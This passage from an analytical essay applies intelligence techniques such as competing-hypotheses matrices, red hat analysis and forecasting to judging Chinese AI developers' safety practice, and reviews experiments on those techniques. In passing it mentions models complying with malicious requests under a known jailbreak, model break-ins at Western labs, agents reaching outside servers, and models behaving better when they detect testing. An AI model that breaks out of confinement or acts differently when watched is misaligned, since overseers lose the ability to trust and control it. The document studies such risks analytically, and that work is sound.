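8. Name future events that would change the ranking.

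Four hypotheses cover most of what people say about the leading Chinese developers. Treating the developers as a group keeps the example short, but an analyst with enough evidence should fill in one matrix for each company.

- Similar: their safety practice and aims are close to those of leading Western laboratories.
- Different priorities: they do competent safety work but put political content, legal compliance and reliable products first.
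- Careless: they put little effort into safety of any kind.
- Hidden: the public record misrepresents a secret programme, whose safety practice could be better or worse than what outsiders see.

Heuer warns against dropping the last hypothesis just because nothing supports it, since a well-run deception would leave little evidence. He separates unproven hypotheses, which have no evidence for them, from disproved ones, which have evidence against them. Before the Indian nuclear tests of 1998, American agencies reported no indication that India would test soon. Heuer thinks analysts using ACH would certainly have listed the possibility that India was planning a test and hiding the preparations.

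The matrix below rates eight items as consistent (C) or inconsistent (I) with each hypothesis. The ratings and weights are the author's illustration, and others could reasonably choose different ones.

| Evidence | Similar | Different priorities | Careless | Hidden | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 17 companies signed safety commitments | C | C | C | C | – |
| 2. DeepSeek works on reward hacking | C | C | C | C | – |
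| 3. Foreigners know of no Chinese accident like the Hugging Face break-in | C | C | C | C | – |
| 4. Only three of 13 laboratories had published safety test results by 2025 | I | C | C | C | 1 |
| 5. A DeepSeek model obeyed 94% of malicious requests under a known jailbreak | I | C | C | C | 1 |
| 6. Refusals of harmful biological questions collapsed at three companies | I | I | C | C | 2 |
| 7. The same DeepSeek model repeated Party talking points more often than its predecessor | C | C | I | C | 1 |
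| 8. Z.ai held back a model's weights for two weeks over hacking risks | C | C | I | C | 2 |
| Number of inconsistent items | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | |
| Weighted score | −4 | −2 | −3 | 0 | |

The weights follow a scheme in the UFMCS handbook. An inconsistent item scores −1 and a consistent one 0. The analyst multiplies that score by the item's credibility and relevance, each rated 2 for high, 1 for medium and 0 for low. Here credibility is medium for figures that outsiders must take on trust from one publisher, and high for Z.ai's delay, because anyone could check whether the model weights were available. Relevance is high for item 6, which shows how several companies' models behaved, and medium for items about one company and for item 4, which concerns only what laboratories publish.

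Item 6 counts against "different priorities" because a competent developer should have noticed such a large drop before release, even if biology was not its main concern. Item 7 is consistent with "similar" because Chinese law would push a developer with Western aims towards the Party's line too. It counts against "careless" because a company that makes little effort of any kind would be unlikely to move its model that way, though the training data may have caused the change without anyone planning it.

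### What the matrix can and cannot tell an analyst

The first three items fit every hypothesis, so they are not diagnostic. Even a careless company could have signed the commitments, worked on reward hacking and kept an accident quiet. An analyst could write an accurate, encouraging page about Chinese AI safety using only these three items. Heuer would have her move them from the matrix to a separate list.

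Heuer says that the hypothesis with the fewest inconsistent items is probably the most likely, and none of the remaining items is inconsistent with "hidden". But that is because "hidden" is vague. A secret programme might have any kind of safety practice, and whoever ran it could arrange the public record in almost any way, so hardly anything could contradict the hypothesis.

Heuer tells analysts not to let the matrix decide the conclusion, and here they should depart from it. The UFMCS checklist for possible deception covers whether the rival has the motive, opportunity and means to deceive, whether it has done so before, how easily it could manipulate the sources, and whether sources conflict. China has a motive, since foreigners might try to copy or obstruct a leading programme, and it developed its first nuclear weapons in secret. It can easily arrange speeches and published frameworks,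 but it can't easily fake the behaviour of a model that foreigners have downloaded, although a developer can choose to release only its weaker models. None of this shows that a hidden programme exists, so an analyst might list that hypothesis separately and rank the other three on the assumption that the public record is roughly accurate.

"Different priorities" comes first, "careless" second and "similar" last, with or without the weights. But the order of the top two depends on one company's motives during two weeks in August. If the analyst decides that Z.ai delayed its release mainly for publicity, item 8 becomes consistent with carelessness, because a careless company might do the same. The weighted score for "careless" then rises from −3 to −1, above "different priorities" at −2. At the sixth step, the analyst would try to find out what Z.ai did in those two weeks, for example whether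 its security partners received the model early enough to fix the flaws it found.

Dependent items can distort the ranking too. Item 6 covers Tencent, ByteDance and MiniMax in one row. Giving each company its own row would raise the number of items against "different priorities" from one to three. On a simple count, it would then fall behind "careless", which has two, even though the analyst had learned nothing new. The three falls appeared on the same benchmark and came with the same change, to reasoning models. If the benchmark wrongly scored some of that reasoning as compliance, all three results would be wrong. Three falls are still better evidence about the industry than one, but they aren't three independent findings. Adding up scores, as UFMCS does, gives such items the right weight only if the analyst has already merged them.

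A matrix of Cs and Is also omits differences of degree. Heuer suggests that an analyst can replace each letter with an estimate of how probable the item would be if the hypothesis were true. Suppose, with invented figures, that the collapse in refusals had a probability of 0.1 if Chinese developers are similar to Western ones, 0.3 if they have different priorities and 0.7 if they are careless, and that the figures for Z.ai's delay are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1. If the three hypotheses start out equally likely and the two items are independent under each hypothesis, multiplying gives 0.06, 0.12 and 0.07. Dividing each by their sum, 0.25, gives 24% for "similar", 48% for "different priorities" and 28% for "careless".

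If the delay was largely for publicity, the analyst might raise its probability under carelessness from 0.1 to 0.3. The hypotheses' probabilities then become 15%, 31% and 54%. This is the same reversal as before, but neither leading hypothesis is far ahead.

Under the ODNI standards for reporting such a result, "likely" means a probability of 55–80%, "roughly even chance" means 45–55% and "unlikely" means 20–45%. Analysts must not give a likelihood and their confidence in the evidence in the same sentence. With the first set of figures, an analyst would write that there is a roughly even chance that Chinese developers do competent work with different priorities, and that the other two explanations are unlikely. She would then add that her confidence is low, because the judgment depends on few items of evidence and on the assumption that nobody is hiding a programme.

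Two people who disagree can each fill in the matrix and compare cells. If they differ only over item 8, they can limit their argument to Z.ai rather than debating China as a whole.

### Red hat analysis

In red hat analysis, which the CIA calls red team analysis, analysts try to reason as a particular foreign person or group would. UFMCS offers six starting questions, adapted from the strategist Ken Booth, including what the other person's problems, pains, ambitions and experiences are, how our actions look to them, and why they feel threatened.

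An analyst asking why DeepSeek did not answer the Future of Life Institute's safety survey in 2026 may imagine herself in the same position and think that a company with good results would have answered. A red hat team would instead reason as a DeepSeek manager. The company is short of chips and wants to build AGI. The year before, an American government report on its models had used the term "adversary AI", so a survey from an American organisation may look like a trap. A careful manager might leave it unanswered, so the silence is weaker evidence of carelessness than it first seemed.

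The team should then test its reasoning on a case where it knows the outcome. Z.ai faces much the same pressures as DeepSeek, and it answered. Those pressures therefore make DeepSeek's silence understandable but don't fully explain it. Either the two companies see the risks differently or DeepSeek had less to report.

Red hat analysis depends on how well the team knows the people it is imitating, as Kent's story of the mock Kremlin suggests. A team for this question would need people who have worked in Chinese technology companies. Without them, it may project its own thinking onto Chinese developers.

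### Devil's advocacy and assumption reversal

A devil's advocate builds the strongest case against a view that a group holds firmly. In the UFMCS version, the advocate first argues for the opposite view, using evidence that the group ignored and looking for new evidence. She then attacks the original view by looking for faulty or missing reasons and unstated assumptions.

If a group is sure that Chinese laboratories are reckless about losing control of their systems, a devil's advocate argues that those laboratories are at least as careful as American ones. She cites the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, the weakened American pledges to pause, and China's assessments of models before release.

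She then turns to the group's own case. The group relies on refusals, which are poor evidence about confinement, and assumes that a laboratory with good internal controls would tell foreigners about them.

The advocate's opening case is as one-sided as the group's, and it does not show that Chinese laboratories are careful. But the group now knows that it was more confident than its evidence justified. It should use her case as a list of points to check rather than adopt it as the new estimate, as happened with Team B.

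Assumption reversal is quicker. The analyst states the opposite of something she believes and asks under what circumstances it would be true. The Defense Intelligence Agency has a similar exercise called "180 Degrees", in which analysts reverse the whole question.

Many Western observers assume that a careful laboratory publishes more about its safety tests. The reverse could be true if the tests had found a working method for making a dangerous pathogen. The laboratory would still be expected to tell its regulator or a trusted tester, so the analyst should look for signs that it did.

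An analyst can reverse the optimistic belief that competition over products will make Chinese developers fix dangerous behaviour. Competition could instead lead them to hide it, since customers see only whether the model appears to have done the job. If she had relied on market pressure, she should then ask whether developers look for misbehaviour that customers would never notice.

### Indicators stated in advance

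Heuer's final step is to identify future events that would show the judgment was wrong, which makes them harder to explain away if they happen. These indicators need numbers, dates and names to avoid the looseness of Carnegie's litmus test for CnAISDA.

The list below covers the four hypotheses over one year. "Leading developers" means Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Z.ai, named here so that nobody can change the group later. The author chose the thresholds, and someone else might set them higher or lower.

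| Hypothesis | What one would expect within a year | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Similar | At least four of the seven publish tests of their own models for deception or resistance to correction, including failures. At least one lets outsiders examine an internal model. | None of the seven does either. |
| Different priorities | New models resist attempts to draw out banned political content much better than attempts to get help with hacking or biology. Developers publish more on reliable agents than on agents that resist correction. | Misuse safeguards catch up with those of Claude and GPT at four or more developers, or regulators publicly delay a release over loss of control. |
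| Careless | At least four release models that fail against jailbreaks already public on the release date. Refusal rates swing sharply between versions. Developers repair faults only after outsiders publish them. | At least three delay a release to fix a danger that no outsider had reported. |
| Hidden | Outside estimates find large amounts of computing power that no known company or model accounts for. Several senior researchers stop publishing without joining a known company. | Outside estimates trace nearly all of China's advanced chips to known users. |

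The analyst should also write down how likely each event is under each hypothesis. Suppose she puts the chance of seeing outside access to an internal model within a year at 40% if Chinese developers are similar to Western ones, 10% if they have different priorities and 2% if they are careless. Her starting probabilities for these hypotheses are the earlier figures of 24%, 48% and 28%. If she sees such access, the probability that the developers are similar rises from 24% to 64%. If the year passes without it, that probability falls only to 17%. Writing the estimates down first commits her to the size of each change before she knows which hypothesis the result will favor.

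Looking for researchers who fall silent has worked before. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that foreign journals had stopped publishing work on nuclear fission, concluded that the research had become secret, and wrote to Stalin urging a Soviet bomb programme. But AI researchers also stop publishing when their employers want to protect commercial secrets, as many in the United States have. The indicator therefore covers people who stop publishing and don't turn up at a known company.

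Some indicators are easy to stage. UFMCS warns that a well-developed set of indicators might mislead the people who rely on it. For example, a government that knew foreigners were counting published safety tests could tell companies to publish more. Faking results would be harder if foreigners downloaded a model and attacked it themselves. A developer could still train its model to resist the jailbreaks on a published list, so testers should keep some of their methods secret until the model is released.

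## What tests of the techniques have found

American intelligence agencies trained analysts in structured techniques for years without checking whether trained analysts reached better answers. The National Academy of Sciences, which advises the US government, examined the quality of intelligence analysis in 2011. According to *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015), a key theme of its report was that agencies should systematically track the accuracy of their analysts' forecasts.

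RAND's *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2016) reviewed 63 intelligence publications. The minority that used structured techniques considered a wider range of possible outcomes than the rest, but the analysts who wrote them may have been more careful or had more time. The report suggested controlled experiments, which can deal with this problem by assigning people to a technique at random. Most of the experiments so far have tested ACH.

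### Experiments on ACH

ACH is only useful if analysts have the bias it targets. A 1989 experiment suggested that they do. Martin Tolcott and colleagues asked pairs of US Army intelligence analysts which of three routes an enemy would take, and then gave them 45 reports. Equal numbers of reports supported the two most likely routes, and the rest were neutral. The analysts generally became more confident in their first choice anyway. They usually recognised when a report contradicted that choice, but gave such reports less weight and sometimes dismissed them as deception.

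*Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004) describes that experiment and one of the team's own, which also appeared in a 2008 journal article with Paul Lehner as first author. Twenty-four employees of a research company investigated a 1989 explosion on the battleship USS Iowa. They weighed three explanations: a crewman had rammed bags of gunpowder into the gun too hard, static electricity had ignited the powder, or a gun captain had planted a device. Half, chosen at random, filled in an ACH matrix. Everyone read 60 items of evidence in four rounds and divided 100 points among the explanations after each round. The early evidence favoured ramming and sabotage, while the evidence as a whole slightly favoured static electricity.

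On average, both groups still thought at the end that ramming was the most likely cause. The researchers also measured how strongly people's confidence in an explanation predicted how favourably they rated the next round's evidence for it. The correlation, which would be 0 if earlier beliefs had no such influence, was 0.28 in the ACH group and 0.36 in the other, too small a difference to rule out chance. ACH seemed to help people who had never worked in intelligence analysis (0.19 against 0.77), but this compares seven people with five. It made no clear difference to people who had worked in the field.

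This task resembled real analysis because the evidence was technical and the experts contradicted one another. However, nobody has conclusively established what caused the explosion, so the experiment could measure bias but not accuracy.

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, tested analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) on a task with a known answer. The participants were 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation, with an average of 14 months' experience. Half, chosen at random, took a half-day ACH course and then had to use the technique. The others took the course after the experiment.

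Each analyst read about a captured man who belonged to one of four fictional tribes, which made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of the local population. The analysts knew how common each of 12 traits, such as having a job or speaking a certain language, was in each tribe, and which of these traits the man had. Applying Bayes' rule to the tribes' shares and his traits (treated as independent) gives an 8%, 15%, 46% and 31% chance, in the same order, that he belonged to each tribe.

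Nine of the 25 analysts who used ACH picked the right tribe, as did eight of the 24 others who gave an answer. Guessing would have got about a quarter right. The analysts were also asked for the probability of each tribe, and the ACH group's estimates were off by 26 percentage points on average, compared with 21 for the other group. With so few people, the result is compatible with anything from ACH cutting the error by two points to raising it by 11. Each analyst's four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but the total averaged 177% in the ACH group and 154% in the other.

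ACH has no step for base rates, and only three of its users took the tribes' sizes into account, compared with 13 of the untrained analysts. Only five users followed Heuer's recommendation to rank the tribes by inconsistent evidence alone, and only one rated the evidence consistently throughout. Fifteen ACH users, but only one untrained analyst, checked whether their conclusion would hold if their assumptions changed. ACH users were also much better at judging which traits were informative, but this did not make their answers more accurate.

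Defenders of ACH can object that real problems are never so tidy, but the researchers reply that a technique that doesn't help with an easy problem is unlikely to help with a hard one. That is probably true of combining evidence. But Heuer also recommends ACH because it makes analysts consider explanations they would have overlooked, and this task listed all four tribes at the start. Participants also had no long-held opinions about the tribes, whereas many people do about Chinese laboratories. The experiment is therefore a good test of ACH's scoring but a poor test of whether ACH can weaken a fixed belief.

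A researcher at King's College London built a more lifelike test from the evidence American agencies had on Iraq's weapons before 2003. It used the version of Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) that Britain's Cabinet Office teaches. ACH had no statistically significant effect on confirmation bias or on how much the order of the information swayed people. The experiment had a 78% chance of detecting a large effect but a 45% chance of detecting a medium-sized one, so it may have missed a modest benefit.

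*Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* (Dhami, Belton and colleagues, 2024) summarises a larger trial in which 191 law students investigated a suspect. Half learned ACH, and the rest only received information about cognitive bias. Both groups mostly chose questions that could clear the suspect, and both lowered their estimates of his guilt. Only about a third of the ACH group reported using the matrix.

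The 2024 paper also gives reason to doubt that analysts are strongly biased. Sixty-two Dutch military analysts and officer cadets read evidence on pairs of hypotheses. Of these, 66% weighed evidence for and against each hypothesis, and only 19% relied on supporting evidence alone. But unlike the army analysts of 1989, these participants had not formed a view before they saw the evidence. Both results could be right, since people may weigh evidence fairly until they have an opinion to defend.

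*Critical review of the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses technique* (2024) covers six experiments and concludes that ACH as a whole does little or nothing to improve judgments and may make them worse, though parts of it may help. An analyst who builds a matrix about Chinese developers should therefore not trust a ranking that comes from counting inconsistent items. Starting from base rates and estimating how probable each item is under each hypothesis is safer. The sensitivity check is worth keeping, since it showed how much depended on Z.ai's motive for delaying a release.

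There is less evidence on the other techniques. *Evaluating the Efficacy of Structured Analytic Techniques (SATs)* (2023) reports that a method for defining analytical questions helped people notice critical information and perform more accurately. In experiments published in 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that groups produced more and better ideas when someone really disagreed with them than when someone played devil's advocate. This suggests that a team judging Chinese laboratories should include someone who holds the minority view, instead of asking a member of the majority to argue for it.

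### Replacing one bias with its opposite

Welton Chang, Elissabeth Berdini, David Mandel and Philip Tetlock argue in *Restructuring Structured Analytic Techniques in Intelligence* (2018) that many biases come in opposite pairs, such as overconfidence and underconfidence. A technique that pushes everyone away from one bias may create the opposite bias in some people, and will worsen it in those who already have it.

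Agencies often don't know whether their analysts are overconfident or underconfident. Mandel and Alan Barnes checked more than 2,000 forecasts by Canadian government analysts and found that the analysts were underconfident. When the analysts called events likely, those events happened more often than the forecasts implied. Teaching these analysts to doubt themselves more would have made their forecasts less useful.

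Mirror-imaging and the presumption of recklessness also form such a pair. Team B tried to correct mirror-imaging and ended up concluding that the Soviet Union wanted to win a nuclear war. In the same way, a course on mirror-imaging might help an analyst who assumes that DeepSeek's managers think like Anthropic's, but worsen the judgment of a colleague who already distrusts those managers. The two analysts need different corrections, and a course can't provide them until someone has checked each analyst's past judgments against what outsiders later learned.

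Chang and his co-authors also argue that the techniques add random error by splitting one judgment into many small ones, each of which an analyst can make inconsistently. The British experiment supports this argument, since 24 of the 25 ACH users rated evidence inconsistently. Random error matters even when nobody is biased, because two equally fair analysts may give a minister different answers.

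### The defence that techniques make reasoning visible

Defenders of structured techniques can accept all this and still value them for showing how an analyst reached a conclusion. Heuer wrote that a matrix can show exactly where analysts disagree. Accuracy is also an imperfect measure, since someone who reasons well can be wrong through bad luck. In *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?*, Riehle names three tests that agencies use, all of which he thinks are flawed: whether analysis met professional standards, whether it was accurate, and whether it made a difference to a decision-maker.

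The defence is reasonable, but a matrix shows an analyst's reasoning only if the analyst used it. In the British experiment, nine of the 25 ACH users reached a final conclusion that did not match their own matrix. All 16 untrained analysts whose working the researchers could follow reached conclusions that matched their working. RAND also found that the assumptions and logic behind some published uses of the techniques were unclear. Readers of such a report may wrongly believe they have seen why the analyst reached the conclusion.

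Matrix scores can also lead analysts who agree about the evidence to prefer different explanations. Suppose two analysts agree that five items count mildly against one explanation and that three items count somewhat more strongly against another. Both score mild evidence at −1, but the first analyst scores the stronger items at −2 and her colleague scores them at −1. Her totals are −5 and −6, so she prefers the first explanation. Her colleague's totals are −5 and −3, which favor the second. They could avoid this by writing down probabilities, or at least by defining −2 before they start.

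Groups that use ACH together also show bias. In a 2008 experiment by Convertino and colleagues, nine groups of three students used a collaborative version. Confirmation bias appeared in every kind of group, but it was stronger where members started with similar beliefs. The sample was tiny, but the result is a reason to have people who disagree about China fill in the matrix together.

### Imagining the other side's view

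People often suggest countering mirror-imaging by putting yourself in the other person's place. Tal Eyal, Mary Steffel and Nicholas Epley tested this advice in 25 experiments, reported in *Perspective Mistaking* (2018). Some participants were told to take another person's perspective, and others were not. They then judged, for example, what emotion a face expressed, whether someone was lying, or which activities their spouse would enjoy.

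Most people surveyed beforehand expected perspective-taking to improve accuracy, but the experiments found no consistent evidence that it did. If anything, it made people slightly less accurate, and it sometimes made them more confident. It reduced their tendency to assume that others were like themselves, but what they relied on instead was no more accurate. An analyst who stops assuming that a Chinese manager thinks as she does may likewise rely on a stereotype instead.

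In the last experiment, imagining the partner's perspective did not help people predict the partner's opinions. People who could talk to their partner first made better predictions, which is unsurprising because the conversation gave them new information. But a company facing export controls may have a reason to mislead, which partners usually do not.

Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong studied conflicts, which are closer to an intelligence analyst's work. For *Role Thinking* (2011), they gave participants disguised descriptions of nine real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute and a hostile takeover. Participants considered how each side would see the situation, then chose its likely decision from a short list. Students got 33% right and naval postgraduates, whom the researchers counted as experts, got 31%, compared with 28% expected from guessing.

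The researchers compared this with simulated interaction, in which students take the roles of the parties and negotiate until they reach a decision. Their decisions matched the real ones 60% of the time. One person thinking alone has to predict how each side will respond to the other at every step. Role players don't have to, because they can react to what the others actually do.

Most of the research on simulated interaction comes from Green and Armstrong themselves, so independent replications would make the figure more credible. The method also depends on an accurate description of the conflict, which outsiders may not have. Still, it may be an easy way to improve red hat analysis. To predict how DeepSeek would respond to a request for outside testing, a team could have some members play DeepSeek's managers, others the Chinese regulator and others the foreign testers, and let them negotiate.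 The method is less suited to questions that don't involve negotiation, such as how well DeepSeek isolates its agents.

### What has made judgments more accurate

Philip Tetlock spent years comparing experts' political predictions with what happened. Some of the predictions, made in 1988, were about questions such as whether apartheid would end without violence. The experts often struggled to beat simple statistical models, or even chance. After the National Academy's 2011 report, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the intelligence agencies, ran a forecasting tournament to see what would improve forecasts.

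The organisers used the Brier score, the squared gap between a forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. *Developing expert political judgment* (2016) reports that less than an hour of training improved forecasters' scores by 6 to 11% in each of four years. Practice and cognitive ability also helped. The improvement from training was modest, but hardly any studies have shown as much for ACH, which takes longer to teach.

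Averaging people's judgments is another easy way to improve them. Suppose a sympathetic analyst and a sceptical one forecast whether each of five possible signs of care by Chinese developers will appear over the next year. The sympathiser gives each sign a 70% chance and the sceptic gives each a 20% chance. If two of the five occur, the sympathiser's average Brier score is 0.33 and the sceptic's is 0.28. The average of their forecasts, 45%, scores about 0.24, which is better than either analyst's score (lower is better).

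The Brier score of an average forecast equals the forecasters' average score minus the variance of their forecasts. Here that is 0.305 − 0.0625 = 0.2425. Averaging therefore helps most when forecasters disagree. It can't remove an error that everyone shares, so it would help little if ten analysts had all read the same American reports. A Chinese-speaking analyst who reads different sources would probably add more than another member of the same team.

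In the British experiment, dividing each analyst's four probabilities by their sum, so that they added up to 100%, would have cut the average error from 23 points to 13. A slightly more complicated correction, followed by averaging all 50 analysts' judgments, would have cut it to 9. The researchers caution that averaging random numbers reduced the error by a similar amount, because averages avoid extremes. But averaging the analysts' judgments also improved the ranking of the four tribes, while averaging random numbers did not.

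An American prediction market open only to people with security clearances also seemed to beat conventional intelligence reports. Mandel (2019) favours methods of this kind but thinks readers should be somewhat sceptical of that result. Many reports express probabilities in words, so someone has to guess what number the author had in mind before comparing them with a market.

Training can also reduce confirmation bias. Carey Morewedge and colleagues (2015) had people play a video game that measured their bias, explained it and let them practise avoiding it. According to Dhami and her 2019 co-authors, one session reduced the bias for at least two months. Anne-Laure Sellier, Irene Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) tested whether such training carried over to a realistic decision. In their study, 290 graduate students solved a business case modelled on the launch of the space shuttle Challenger,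 without knowing that it was a test of bias. Those who had already been trained were 29% less likely to choose the biased solution.

A single question may help too. Charles Lord and Mark Lepper returned to their capital punishment experiment in 1984, with Elizabeth Preston. Students told to be fair and unbiased still favoured studies that agreed with them, but students asked whether they would have rated a study the same way if its results had pointed the other way did not. In CAISI's test of DeepSeek, the model complied with 94% of malicious requests when one known jailbreak was used. An analyst can ask whether she would have thought that one jailbreak was enough to judge the model by if it had refused 94% of the requests instead.

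These remedies work best on questions whose answers become known. Friedman (2025) notes in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* that important events in national security are rare, that officials seldom put numbers on their judgments, and that the most important judgments are often classified. Nobody may ever learn how carefully a Chinese laboratory would have handled a stolen model. But an analyst can forecast things that outsiders will soon be able to check, such as whether Moonshot's next open-weight model resists a fixed list of jailbreaks on the day it is released. Twenty such forecasts would show whether she is usually too kind or too harsh, which would help others decide how far to trust her judgments that can't be checked.

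In *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026) argue for combining forecasting methods with structured techniques. Indicators are an obvious place to start, because an analyst who gives each one a probability and a date has made a forecast that others can score.

### Asking and testing instead of guessing

The last experiment by Eyal and her co-authors suggests that an analyst who wants to know what Chinese developers think should ask them. Foreigners can do this in several ways, each of which can mislead them.

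Expert dialogues are the easiest to arrange. In March 2024 scientists including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao met in Beijing and signed a statement that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. The statement is direct evidence of what those scientists think, but the scientists who attend such meetings are mostly the ones who worry about AI. Dialogues are more useful for finding out what people mean. A foreigner could describe an agent that reaches an outside server during training and ask a Chinese expert who would hear of it and who could stop the run, instead of asking whether the expert takes loss of control seriously. The answer would show whether the expert is thinking of the same danger, but not what happens in practice.

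Interviews can reach engineers and managers who don't attend conferences, but people may not answer honestly if they fear the consequences. Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick measured this effect in a 2024 study of Chinese public opinion. Surveys that ask directly usually find that more than 90% of Chinese citizens support the government. When the researchers used a method that hid individual answers, support for the Communist Party fell to between 50% and 70%.

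A survey of AI engineers could use this method, which is called a list experiment. Half the engineers would see four ordinary statements about their company and say only how many were true. The other half would see the same four and a fifth, such as "We released a model despite a safety problem that staff had reported." If the first group averaged 1.9 and the second 2.2, about 30% of engineers would be saying that the fifth statement was true, and nobody could tell which ones. The survey would need hundreds of respondents, because small groups differ by chance. It would be most useful if engineers in California answered the same questions.

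Visits let outsiders see a workplace, but hosts can prepare for them. In January 1991 British and American inspectors toured laboratories of Biopreparat, the secret Soviet biological weapons organisation. Ken Alibek, who helped to organise the deception, later described how staff hid evidence of their work. The inspectors still saw dents in the walls of a steel chamber that looked like the marks of explosive tests. Their hosts said workmen had made them with hammers. At another site, a scientist let slip that his laboratory worked on smallpox. The inspectors left more suspicious than they had arrived. A company could probably prepare an AI laboratory for visitors more easily, since switching off a program leaves no physical marks. Visitors would learn more by asking to see records that take time to fake, such as months of alerts from the system that monitors the company's agents.

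In joint testing, both sides measure the same thing together. In the 1980s the Reagan administration said the Soviet Union had probably broken a 150-kiloton limit on underground nuclear tests. American analysts estimated the size of Soviet explosions from their seismic waves, using a method calibrated largely on tests in Nevada. But the hot rock deep under Nevada absorbs more of the waves than the rock under the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan, so an explosion of the same size looked bigger in Kazakhstan. Many seismologists had pointed this out. In 1988 each country let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its test site, and the results supported the seismologists.

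Measuring the Soviet explosion helped American analysts interpret others that they could only observe from a distance. It could not prove that every earlier test had been legal, because the Soviet Union knew in advance which explosion the Americans would measure. Joint work on AI could have a similar use. American and Chinese testers could each test the same downloaded model for the same danger, then compare their results and methods. If the Chinese team reported a low risk because it had mainly checked for banned content, the comparison would show that the two sides had meant different things by anquan. Neither government would have to show the other its best models, though each might worry about revealing its methods of attack.

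Researchers can test open-weight models directly without anyone's cooperation. They can choose the questions, ask them in Chinese as well as English, repeat them and publish their methods so that others can check the results. A company can't coach a model for a test the company hasn't seen, though it could coach its staff for an interview. But a model may behave better when it detects that it is being tested. Testers can partly prevent this by disguising their tests as ordinary work.

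Such tests don't show how a company controls the models it keeps for its own use. Foreigners would have to learn that from people who work there, from records the company agreed to show them, or from an accident.
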